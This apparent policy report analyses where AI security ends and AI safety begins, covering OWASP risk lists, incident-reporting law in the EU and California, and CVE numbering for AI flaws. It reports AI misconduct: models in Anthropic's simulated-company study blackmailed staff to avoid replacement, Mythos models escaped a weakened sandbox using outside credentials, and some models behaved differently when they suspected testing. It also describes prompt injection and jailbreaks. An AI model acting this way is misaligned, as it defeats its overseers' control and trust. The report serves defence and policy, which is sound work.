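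OWASP revised the list in August 2026 and moved misinformation up to seventh place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP now defines misinformation as wrong or unsupported information that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. Prompt injection remained first because security practitioners consider it the greatest danger. If OWASP had ranked only by the number of recorded incidents, prompt injection would have missed the top ten and misinformation would have been near the top.

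OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts also show that much of what people record as AI security incidents may involve no attacker.

A better argument for including some accidents comes from the list's third-place entry, *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. The model can then do damage whether its output is manipulated or just unexpected or ambiguous. If the surgery's assistant has no permission to delete records, it cannot delete them by mistake or because of instructions in a stranger's letter. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, argues in an OWASP announcement (2026) that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and limit what it can do.

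The argument works less well for misinformation. Restricting an assistant's permissions will not stop it from giving a patient a wrong diagnosis. Most of the measures OWASP recommends against misinformation are ordinary ways of improving quality, such as supplying the model with reliable sources, checking its answers and training its users. Security teams can help with these measures, but they have no particular expertise in judging whether a diagnosis is right.

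OWASP published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025, and its last entry is *rogue agents*. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, associate the entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the category includes both compromised and misaligned agents, so an attacker may or may not be involved. *OWASP ASI10*, a guide to the entry by the security company PointGuard AI, describes an agent with the goal of minimising costs that deletes a company's backups to save on storage, although nobody has attacked it or told it to delete them.

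### The model as an insider

The agent that deleted the backups might not have known that the company needed them, or it might have known and deleted them anyway. Google DeepMind researchers treat these as different problems. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discuss how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work. They describe four areas of risk:

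- *Misuse*: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- *Structural risks*: harm arises from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. If the agent knew this and overloaded the line anyway, against its developer's intentions, the failure would be misalignment.

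Deciding what a model "knows" is difficult, and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They include cases where a model has learned a bias as a kind of instinct, or has come to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. Some people would call these mistakes. Shah and colleagues accept that their four areas overlap, because the areas are meant to group risks that call for similar remedies.

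They leave mistakes to standard safety engineering, such as testing a system and introducing it in stages. For misalignment they propose two lines of defence. The first is to train the model not to pursue the wrong goals. The second, which borrows from computer security, is to limit the damage if that training fails. They treat the model as an "untrusted insider", restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. In a diagram, they write of misalignment that "the AI is an adversary".

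An *insider threat* is a danger from someone who already has legitimate access. A hospital pharmacist holds the keys to the drug cupboard, so locking it doesn't protect against a dishonest pharmacist. Instead, the hospital counts the drugs and asks for a second signature, which it can do without suspecting this pharmacist or knowing why a pharmacist might steal. The surgery can use the same approach with its assistant, which already has access to patients' records.

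Anthropic made the comparison explicit in a 2025 study. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Some models faced replacement by a newer version, and others had a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans. According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer sometimes behaved like malicious insiders when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. This included blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic's text, reprinted in an appendix to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), compares such a model to a trusted colleague who suddenly begins to work against the company.

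The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. However, Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* and Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describe cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which models attacked real organisations' systems. Those models were instructed to hack, but not to hack those organisations. Mondaq observes that the harm looks the same to the victims whatever went wrong at the developer's end.

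Some security researchers now include misalignment in their field. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers, 16 of them on governance and alignment. It includes threats in which nobody plants anything harmful and there may never be an identifiable attack. It leaves out bias and toxic content in ordinary chatbots, and the use of AI to write malware or phishing emails. Chu's boundary is therefore almost the reverse of the one British ministers drew in 2025, when they emphasised criminals and hostile states.

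The opposing view is that misaligned behaviour is a product defect. It comes from the developer's own training, no outsider is involved, and the developer tries to correct it by training the model differently. Qi and colleagues put "uncontrolled rogue AIs" among the long-term concerns of safety, alongside self-driving cars that hit pedestrians. The comparison with an employee is also imperfect. A dishonest pharmacist has a life and debts outside the hospital, and may fear prison. A developer cannot threaten a model with prison, but it can examine and change the model far more thoroughly than a hospital could examine or change a pharmacist.

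But ordinary safety methods may not be enough, even if a failure is called a defect. If a model behaves well when it appears to be in a test and differently elsewhere, its test results are not a fair sample of how it behaves in use. A security engineer would instead ask what harm the model could do with the access it has. This is a good reason to use security methods against misalignment, even if one doubts that a model can intend anything.

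It therefore makes sense to divide the work between the two fields. Training a model to have the right goals is AI safety. Containing a model that may not have them uses the methods of AI security. It also protects some of the same things, because the permissions and monitoring that a misaligned model might bypass are parts of the AI system. Safety and security also overlapped in the Germanwings crash, a safety event in which the locked cockpit door, a security measure, kept the captain out.

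### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Developers try to measure how often a model oversteps its limits. One way is to put it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which it can work without affecting other systems. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

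| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

For Mythos 5.2 this comes to at least 55 scenarios. The rate does not predict how often the model would do the same in ordinary use, where the barriers should be stronger and most tasks do not require crossing them. It also does not show that the model wanted to harm anyone. A doctor who borrows a colleague's password to finish the day's prescriptions has broken security rules, but probably only wanted to get the work done.

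The fall from 39% to 3.1% across two versions of Mythos looks like a developer correcting a defect, and Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests more often, and the percentages alone don't show how much. Anthropic also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, tests by outside organisations and research into the model's internals.

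## What changes in practice when a problem is called a security problem?

In many organisations, labelling a report "security" determines which team receives it, as the bounty rules of AI companies show. The label can also determine which authority hears about the problem, and how soon.

Suppose a lender in Dublin uses an AI agent to assess loan applications. It bought the agent from a software company in Cork and runs it on its own computers. The agent reads web pages about applicants' employers, and it can also open customer records and send email. It could leak the same 3,000 records in two ways:

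- *The attack.* An employer's web page contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by emailing the records to an outside address.
- *The accident.* The agent emails an employer to confirm one applicant's salary and attaches the whole customer file. Nobody has tampered with anything.

The customers lose their privacy either way, but a thief who wanted the records is probably more dangerous to them than a payroll clerk who received them by mistake.

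### Attack details in incident reports

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework of 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI website that gives its writers' own views, says ETSI and ISO are considering building on the framework. The post argues that the security community may not adopt it, because it leaves out what security teams most need to know about an attack.

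After the attack in Dublin, other lenders would want to know how easily somebody could repeat it, how many people know how it was done, and which other products share the weak component. The answers also affect how much to publish. Defenders lose little by announcing a weakness that attackers already know about, but if hardly anyone knows about it, an announcement before there is a fix mainly helps attackers.

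Many harmful incidents involve no attack to describe. In one of the post's examples, a British traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined somebody unconnected with it. In another, Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl. Requiring a description of the attack would make no sense in either case, and the post warns that such requirements can obscure the information that matters.

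The post proposes either leaving security incidents to a separate system or adding security questions to the common framework, which people would answer only when relevant. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine safety-critical industries for lessons on AI incident reporting in the United States. It covers only safety and rights incidents and excludes those in which outsiders compromise a system.

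Adding questions to one form seems better than running two systems, because on the first day the lender may know only that an email went out with the wrong file attached. With two systems, the lender's first guess would determine who investigates, whereas with one form somebody can add the details of the attack when they find the web page. The post accepts that even separate systems would need a clear way to pass a case from safety to security, since it may be unclear at first whether an incident reveals a vulnerability.

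### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the requirement applies to the company in Cork, which is the provider here.

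Whether an incident is serious depends on the harm, not on whether anyone attacked the system. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidance, lists death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Another law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, gives privacy violations as an example of a fundamental-rights incident, so both leaks could qualify. Providers would usually have 15 days to report. AI CERTs, a training company, says the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or an incident that hits critical infrastructure.

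For now, though, the company in Cork does not have to file such a report. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed the rules on which systems are high-risk. It did not postpone Article 73 itself, but Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until those rules start. They start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

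The rules will generally not apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. If the company put the agent on sale in November 2027 and never redesigned it, the company might never have to report a leak under Article 73. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The amendment also changed who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor. The AI Office then informs the national authority. As of July 2026, the Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

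According to the National Law Review, the amendment did not delay the separate reporting duty for the largest general-purpose models. If the lender's agent runs on one of these models, the model's developer may have to report a leak that the company in Cork does not have to report. But the developer can't report a leak it doesn't know about, and neither Irish company has an obvious reason to tell it.

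### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its technical requirements apply from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. The unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu describes two kinds:

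- An *actively exploited vulnerability* is a weakness that, on reliable evidence, an attacker has already used against somebody's system without their consent.
- A *severe incident* harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions.

The attack in Dublin fits the first category once the company in Cork has reliable evidence of it. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines. If the company learns of the attack at nine on Monday morning, it must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a full notification by nine on Thursday. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

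The company files everything through one online platform. Its notification goes to Ireland's computer security incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The Irish team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the agent is on sale. In exceptional cases, the team can delay passing it on for cybersecurity reasons, for example if wider knowledge of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

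The accident is harder to classify. No malicious actor was involved, so it doesn't count as an actively exploited vulnerability. But the definition of a severe incident refers to the effect on the product, and TechTarget says it includes events that compromise sensitive data. The company could argue that the agent's mistake was a routine bug, which is not reportable. Still, the definition seems to cover the accident, because the agent failed to keep the records confidential.

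The law firm Freshfields notes that the duty also covers products that went on sale before December 2027. An old version of the agent could therefore fall under the Cyber Resilience Act but not under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### Theft and loss of control under California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from a database of AI laws, defines four kinds:

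- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in specified ways such as helping to make a biological weapon
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
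- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

SB 53 therefore counts both the theft of weights and loss of control as safety incidents, but only if somebody is hurt. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report under this definition until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. Deception by a model, however, can be reportable before any harm occurs.

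This resulted partly from a compromise. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. That excludes trivial cases, but it works poorly for stolen weights, because a report is most useful before the thief has used them.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

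Neither leak in Dublin would be a critical safety incident, even if the agent ran on a Californian company's model, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

### Which reports are due for the two leaks

The lender has its own duties under laws that have little to do with AI. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives it 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting* notes. Accidental disclosures count as breaches too. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also requires financial companies to report major computer incidents.

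| Law | Who reports to whom | The attack | The accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The lender, to the data-protection authority | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours |
| DORA | The lender, to its financial supervisor | If the incident is major | If the incident is major |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The company in Cork, to the Irish response team and ENISA | Yes, with an early warning within 24 hours | Probably, as a severe incident |
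| AI Act, Article 73 | The company in Cork, to a national authority or the AI Office | Not yet; from December 2027, usually within 15 days | The same as for the attack |
| AI Act, largest general-purpose models | The model's developer, to the AI Office | Possibly, if it learns of the leak | Possibly, if it learns of the leak |
| SB 53 | The model's developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | No | No |

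The attack therefore leads to at least two reports today, from two companies to different authorities, and possibly four. Once Article 73 takes effect, there could be another. The authorities need different information because a data-protection authority looks after the 3,000 customers, while the Irish response team has to warn everyone else who uses the agent.

A lender that built its own agent could also have to report the same leak twice. Financial companies already report incidents under DORA, and according to A&O Shearman, they need to report again under the AI Act only when an incident involves fundamental rights. The leak would meet that condition because it violates privacy.

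The accident must also be reported to the data-protection authority, because the GDPR protects the customers whether or not anyone attacked the agent. The agent could also reject good applicants from one ethnic group because of a bias in its training data. In that case no data has leaked and no one has exploited a flaw, so none of the incident-reporting duties in the table clearly requires the lender or the company in Cork to report the failure today. Article 73 would cover the case from December 2027 if the agent fell within the new rules. Until then, the victims may have to discover the discrimination themselves.

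### How a software flaw gets its number

Security researchers report incidents, but they also report flaws before anyone exploits them. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each flaw that becomes public an identifier, such as CVE-2020-29380, made up of a year and a serial number. A bank and a software company can then be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The programme issued 48,171 identifiers in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

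Hundreds of organisations assign the numbers, many of them companies that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. If a researcher finds the weakness that lets a web page take over the lender's agent, it might go as follows:

1. The researcher tells the company in Cork, and may agree to keep the flaw secret while the company prepares a fix.
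2. The numbering organisation whose remit best fits the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign a number.
3. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the body tells another organisation to assign the number.
4. The organisation publishes a record of the flaw within 72 hours of disclosing the number, and preferably within 24.

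A flaw can get a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, and the number doesn't show how urgent the flaw is. Speakers at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that the programme identifies flaws but does not rank them. The forum was mainly about the strain from AI tools that find flaws faster than people can check and repair them.

To qualify for a CVE number, a flaw must be a weakness that somebody could exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, even if nobody has done so yet. Staff investigating the accident in Dublin could therefore find a flaw that qualifies, even though the leak had no attacker. If the agent attached the whole customer file because it had far more access than its job required, an attacker could use the same weakness.

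### CVE numbers for AI

The CVE rules forbid organisations to accept or reject a flaw solely because it involves a particular type of technology, such as AI or machine learning. A prompt injection that makes an agent leak records should therefore qualify for a CVE entry on the same terms as any other flaw that leaks records.

Some AI flaws have already received vulnerability numbers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for building software, under a class of weakness called "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". A researcher reported it through GitLab's bounty programme. The guidance for that class, also published by CIRCL, warns that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and belong in another class, so security specialists can agree that a flaw deserves a number without knowing how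 to classify it.

Jailbreaks are less likely to count as vulnerabilities. The rules advise against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" defence as one, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. This rule does not mention AI, but a model's refusals seem to fit it well, since no developer claims that they stop everyone. A filter that scans web pages for suspicious phrases would fit too. If the company in Cork added one, a researcher who got past it by rewording the hidden instructions would not necessarily have found a new vulnerability in the filter, but the agent's ability to email customer files at a stranger's request would still be a vulnerability.

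OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses. It generally doesn't number flaws on its own servers either, because it reserves the numbers mainly for software it distributes. This makes some sense, since customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its servers. But the CVE rules also recommend a number when other people need to assess their risk. A company whose records passed through a faulty server would want to know about the flaw even after OpenAI had fixed it.

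NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for a more general limit on the use of CVEs. In NVIDIA's view, a model that reveals traces of its training data is behaving as expected, so the people who build the surrounding system have to protect it, for example by monitoring queries. The CVE programme's AI working group partly agrees. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), it found that most problems arise in applications, not models.

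That is a good reason to look at the application first. The lender's leak, for example, depended on the permissions that the company in Cork gave the agent. But models should still be able to get CVE numbers in some cases. The CVE rules allow a number for a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, including by adding a backdoor. If thousands of companies had downloaded a model with a planted backdoor, they would need a common name for the problem, and the flaw would not be in their applications.

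### Legal protection for outside researchers

A researcher who tests another company's AI system may break its terms of service or even a computer-crime law, so many want some assurance before they start. Whether the work counts as security research can affect their legal risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, which it defined as work on security flaws and vulnerabilities. Someone who shows that the lender's agent can leak records would fit that definition. It is less clear that the policy would protect someone who created hundreds of false applications to find out whether the agent discriminates. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

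Companies can offer testers protection themselves by publishing a disclosure policy that sets out what people may test and how to report flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that more than a third had no channel for reports. The study classed 46 vendors as actively clarifying how they treat AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. Policies generally covered model extraction and unauthorised access to data, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. A comparison with 1,130 AI incidents and 359 academic publications showed that the policies lagged behind both.

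*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system that depends less on whether a problem is labelled a security problem. It uses "flaw" for both safety problems and security vulnerabilities. Researchers would submit standardised reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers of general-purpose AI would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and give researchers a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models.

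The proposal would help researchers who test for discrimination as well as those who find leaks. It would also bring in many more reports, which somebody would have to sort. The CVE programme already struggles with duplicates and false alarms, even though it defines a vulnerability much more narrowly than the proposal defines a flaw.

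## Can one test separate AI security from AI safety?

Anyone who sorts reports of AI flaws into security problems and safety problems needs a rule for telling them apart. Researchers, companies and standards bodies use at least four:

- Under the *cause test*, a problem is one of security if an adversary meant to do harm, and one of safety if nobody did.
- Under the *direction test*, it is one of security if the AI system suffers the harm, and one of safety if the system harms people or things around it.
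- Under the *property test*, it is one of security if the AI system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- Under the *authorisation test*, it is one of security if somebody breaks a rule that the system's owner has set about access or use.

The cause and direction tests come from older branches of engineering, and each sorts problems into security or safety. The property and authorisation tests only identify security problems, so a problem that does not meet them may concern safety or something else, such as copyright.

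### Who uses which test

Lin and colleagues rely mainly on the cause test. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids causing "unintended harmful outcomes" to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define a secure one as resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* adopts both definitions.

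Lin and colleagues divide misuse by its origin. If a patient relies in good faith on wrong medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training data, they call this misuse and place it under safety. If an attacker bypasses the chatbot's filters to make it write malicious code, they place the misuse under security. Few people would say that the patient misused anything, but the division is useful because the first case calls for a more accurate chatbot and the second for filters that are harder to bypass.

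*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also uses the cause test, but limits security to malicious actors "other than the model itself", so under its definition a model can never be the adversary.

Khlaaf's 2023 paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* applies the direction test to AI. Security engineers use *threat modelling* to work out who might attack a system and how. Khlaaf argues that this method is less suited to finding the harm a model does to others, because it is designed to protect a system from its surroundings. She also warns developers not to equate safety with a model doing what they intended. A model built to carry out a lender's discriminatory policy does harm even when it works as intended.

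*For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance, makes nearly the same distinction for regulators, between protecting people from AI (safety) and protecting AI from malicious people (security).

Qi and colleagues use the direction test to describe what each field protects and the cause test to describe the threats it usually covers. They use the property test to list the problems of AI security. For example, reading another person's conversations with a chatbot breaks confidentiality. *Sponge examples*, which are inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible, reduce availability.

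The authorisation test appears where NIST describes misuse as getting round an owner's restrictions, which Vassilev calls "technical restrictions" in his slides. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security to include protection from "unauthorized use".

### Ten cases

In the table, "yes" means that the test classes the case as AI security.

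| Case | Cause | Direction | Property | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear if the attacker owns the web page |
| Indirect prompt injection that leaks email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak for dangerous instructions | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Phishing text written without a jailbreak | Yes | No | No | Depends on what counts as a rule |
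| Sign obscured by snow | No | No | No | No |
| Sign altered by stickers | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Biased loan model | No | No | No | No |
| Invented package name that an attacker registers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent that uses credentials it was not given | Depends on whether an agent can be an adversary | Depends on whose system they open | Yes | Yes |

The tests disagree, or give no clear answer, in six of the ten cases.

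An attacker who poisons training data by breaking into a developer's dataset clearly breaks the owner's rules. But an attacker can also buy a lapsed web domain and fill it with poisoned text. The attacker is then entitled to edit the page, and the developer chooses to download it. The authorisation test is clear only for the break-in, although the two attacks may leave identical backdoors in the model.

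How the property test classifies a jailbreak depends on whether integrity covers the model's refusals. Critics of jailbreak research point out that the bomb-making instructions obtained this way are often naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure however poor the instructions are. They want researchers to study attacks on safeguards in their own right, because later models may give instructions that work.

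Whether a failure counts as one of safety or security may also affect who is liable for the harm. Qi and colleagues call American liability law for AI murky, but suggest that a company with no safeguards could be liable if its model's failure hurt somebody. If the company had followed best practice and a user had bypassed its safeguards, the user's action might break the causal link between the company and the harm. A developer could therefore have a financial reason to describe a harmful answer as a security failure.

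Suppose a criminal planning a phishing attack asks a chatbot for a polite email from a surgery asking patients to log in and confirm their appointments. Surgeries send such emails, so the chatbot has no reason to refuse. The criminal then adds a link to a fake login page. The provider's terms of use probably forbid fraud, but the criminal has not bypassed any technical restriction, so this would not be misuse as Vassilev describes it.

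Lin and colleagues' definitions also don't clearly cover the email. It is not an attack on the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, so it does not fit their definition of security. Whether it fits their definition of safety depends on whose intentions make a harm "unintended", because the criminal intended the fraud and the developer did not. Lin and colleagues seem to mean the criminal's intentions, because they list deliberate misuse to produce disinformation or malicious code under security, even though their definition of security does not cover it.

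The direction test depends only on who suffers the harm, so it gives the same result for snow and stickers. The property test separates them, but only because Qi and colleagues define a system's integrity partly as freedom from "unauthorized manipulation". Without those words, snow would break integrity too. The result of the authorisation test is unclear because the person who placed the stickers broke the road authority's rules but may never have dealt with the carmaker.

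Suppose a model recommends a software package that does not exist, an attacker registers the package's name, and the model then recommends it again. Under the cause test, the first recommendation is a safety problem and the second is a security problem, although the model has not changed. Under the other tests, neither is an AI security problem, because the harm falls on the programmer's computer, the AI system is intact, and registering an unclaimed name does not require the model owner's permission.

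*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* would not class an agent taking a credential that was kept from it as a security problem, because it does not count the model as a possible malicious actor. *For Policy's Sake* defines security as protection from malicious people, yet its examples include stopping agents from copying their own code out of a system. The authorisation test is the most useful here, because an investigator can check which credentials the agent had permission to use without deciding whether it intended anything. The property test also classes the case as security, since the credential is no longer secret once the agent has it.

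No test gives a satisfactory answer in all ten cases. Lin and colleagues' definition of security works better because it requires both an intentional attack and a threat to one of the three properties. Read strictly, it covers the stolen weights, the poisoned data, the leaked email and the stickers. It excludes the phishing text, the snow, the biased model and the invented package. The jailbreak and the agent remain unresolved because people disagree about whether a system's refusals are part of its integrity and whether an agent can be an adversary.

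### How the two fields fit together

People who agree about individual cases may still disagree about whether one field contains the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses safety as the broader term. Its glossary defines safety as the property of being unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". By this definition, the phishing text is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues had already objected to the 2025 edition's broad usage, which the 2026 edition keeps.

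Bengio and colleagues define security much more narrowly, as resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. They define robustness as behaving safely in many circumstances, and include in it resistance to users who deliberately try to make a system act harmfully. A jailbreak is therefore closer to safety than to security by these definitions. They call poor cybersecurity a *risk factor* because it could help malicious people obtain a model and misuse it.

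*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly treats safety as the overall aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes, and security as the part of safety that protects the application from adversaries. According to Qi and colleagues, some people in the security community instead treat safety as part of security.

Using "safety" or "security" to cover both can cause trouble when people from different fields work together. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume it includes security. Policymakers who are used to separating the two might then write rules about accidents and leave out attacks. Something similar happened with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk-management framework for their safety, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity.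 A 2022 law then required them to.

Qi and colleagues would keep safety and security as separate aims but make anyone who manages AI risk responsible for both. In the case of malicious use, for example, training a model to refuse harmful requests is safety work, and protecting those refusals against jailbreaks is security work. Qi and colleagues advise model testers to state which kind of user they have in mind.

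A single measure can also work well for safety but badly for security. A hidden watermark can help people recognise AI-generated text as long as nobody tries to remove it, but a forger can destroy the watermark by rewording the text. Qi and colleagues worry that lawmakers will see watermarks work in ordinary use and expect them to stop forgers too.

Cisco, a networking and security company, puts both fields into one classification. Chang and colleagues define AI safety as helping to ensure systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, in line with human values. Their definition of AI security covers attacks on availability and integrity, as well as unauthorised use. It also includes accountability, because agents act with permissions people have given them, and people need to be able to check and control what the agents do. The agent with the borrowed credentials would fit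 easily under that heading.

One part of the classification covers technical threats and lists 19 possible aims of attackers, 40 techniques and 112 more specific variants. The other part lists 25 kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, scams and encouragement of self-harm. A jailbreak involves both parts, because an attacker uses a technique from the first to produce content from the second. A team with ten jailbreak methods could therefore test all 250 combinations of method and content to see where the safeguards are weakest.

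Merging the fields also makes some terms ambiguous. Chang and colleagues classify hallucinations and unauthorised medical advice as harmful content under the heading "Integrity Compromise". In cybersecurity, an integrity failure is an improper change, so a hospital that searched its records for such failures might find poisoned models mixed with unintentional errors. Chang and colleagues also shorten the name of their scheme to "AI Security Framework", although much of it concerns safety.

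Cisco's comparison of its framework with others needs some caution, because Cisco is judging its own work. Only Cisco's framework receives full marks in all seven categories.

### How sharp should the line be?

The best argument for a sharp line is that safety and security need different evidence. Qi and colleagues describe safety work as reducing a model's average loss, and security work as reducing the largest loss that an adversary can cause. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input from ordinary use, *δ* for a change that an attacker can make and *L* for the loss, a developer who wants safety chooses *θ* to minimise

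E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)]

and one who wants security chooses *θ* to minimise

E[max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*)]

where E is the average over ordinary inputs and "max" means that the attacker picks the worst *δ* for each one.

Suppose the surgery can buy one of two filters that block dangerous doses. Filter A misses one dangerous dose in 10,000 in ordinary use, but a particular phrase switches it off. Filter B misses one in 1,000, and the best known attack gets past it 5% of the time. A is ten times better than B against accidents but 20 times worse against attackers. If the supplier of A reports only that its filter is "99.99% safe", the surgery will not learn about the phrase.

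Qi and colleagues found signs of this kind of omission in developers' reports. In Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models, they counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which referred to AI security problems. Counting words is crude, since a developer can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. But they also say such reports seldom systematically examine models' vulnerability to attack.

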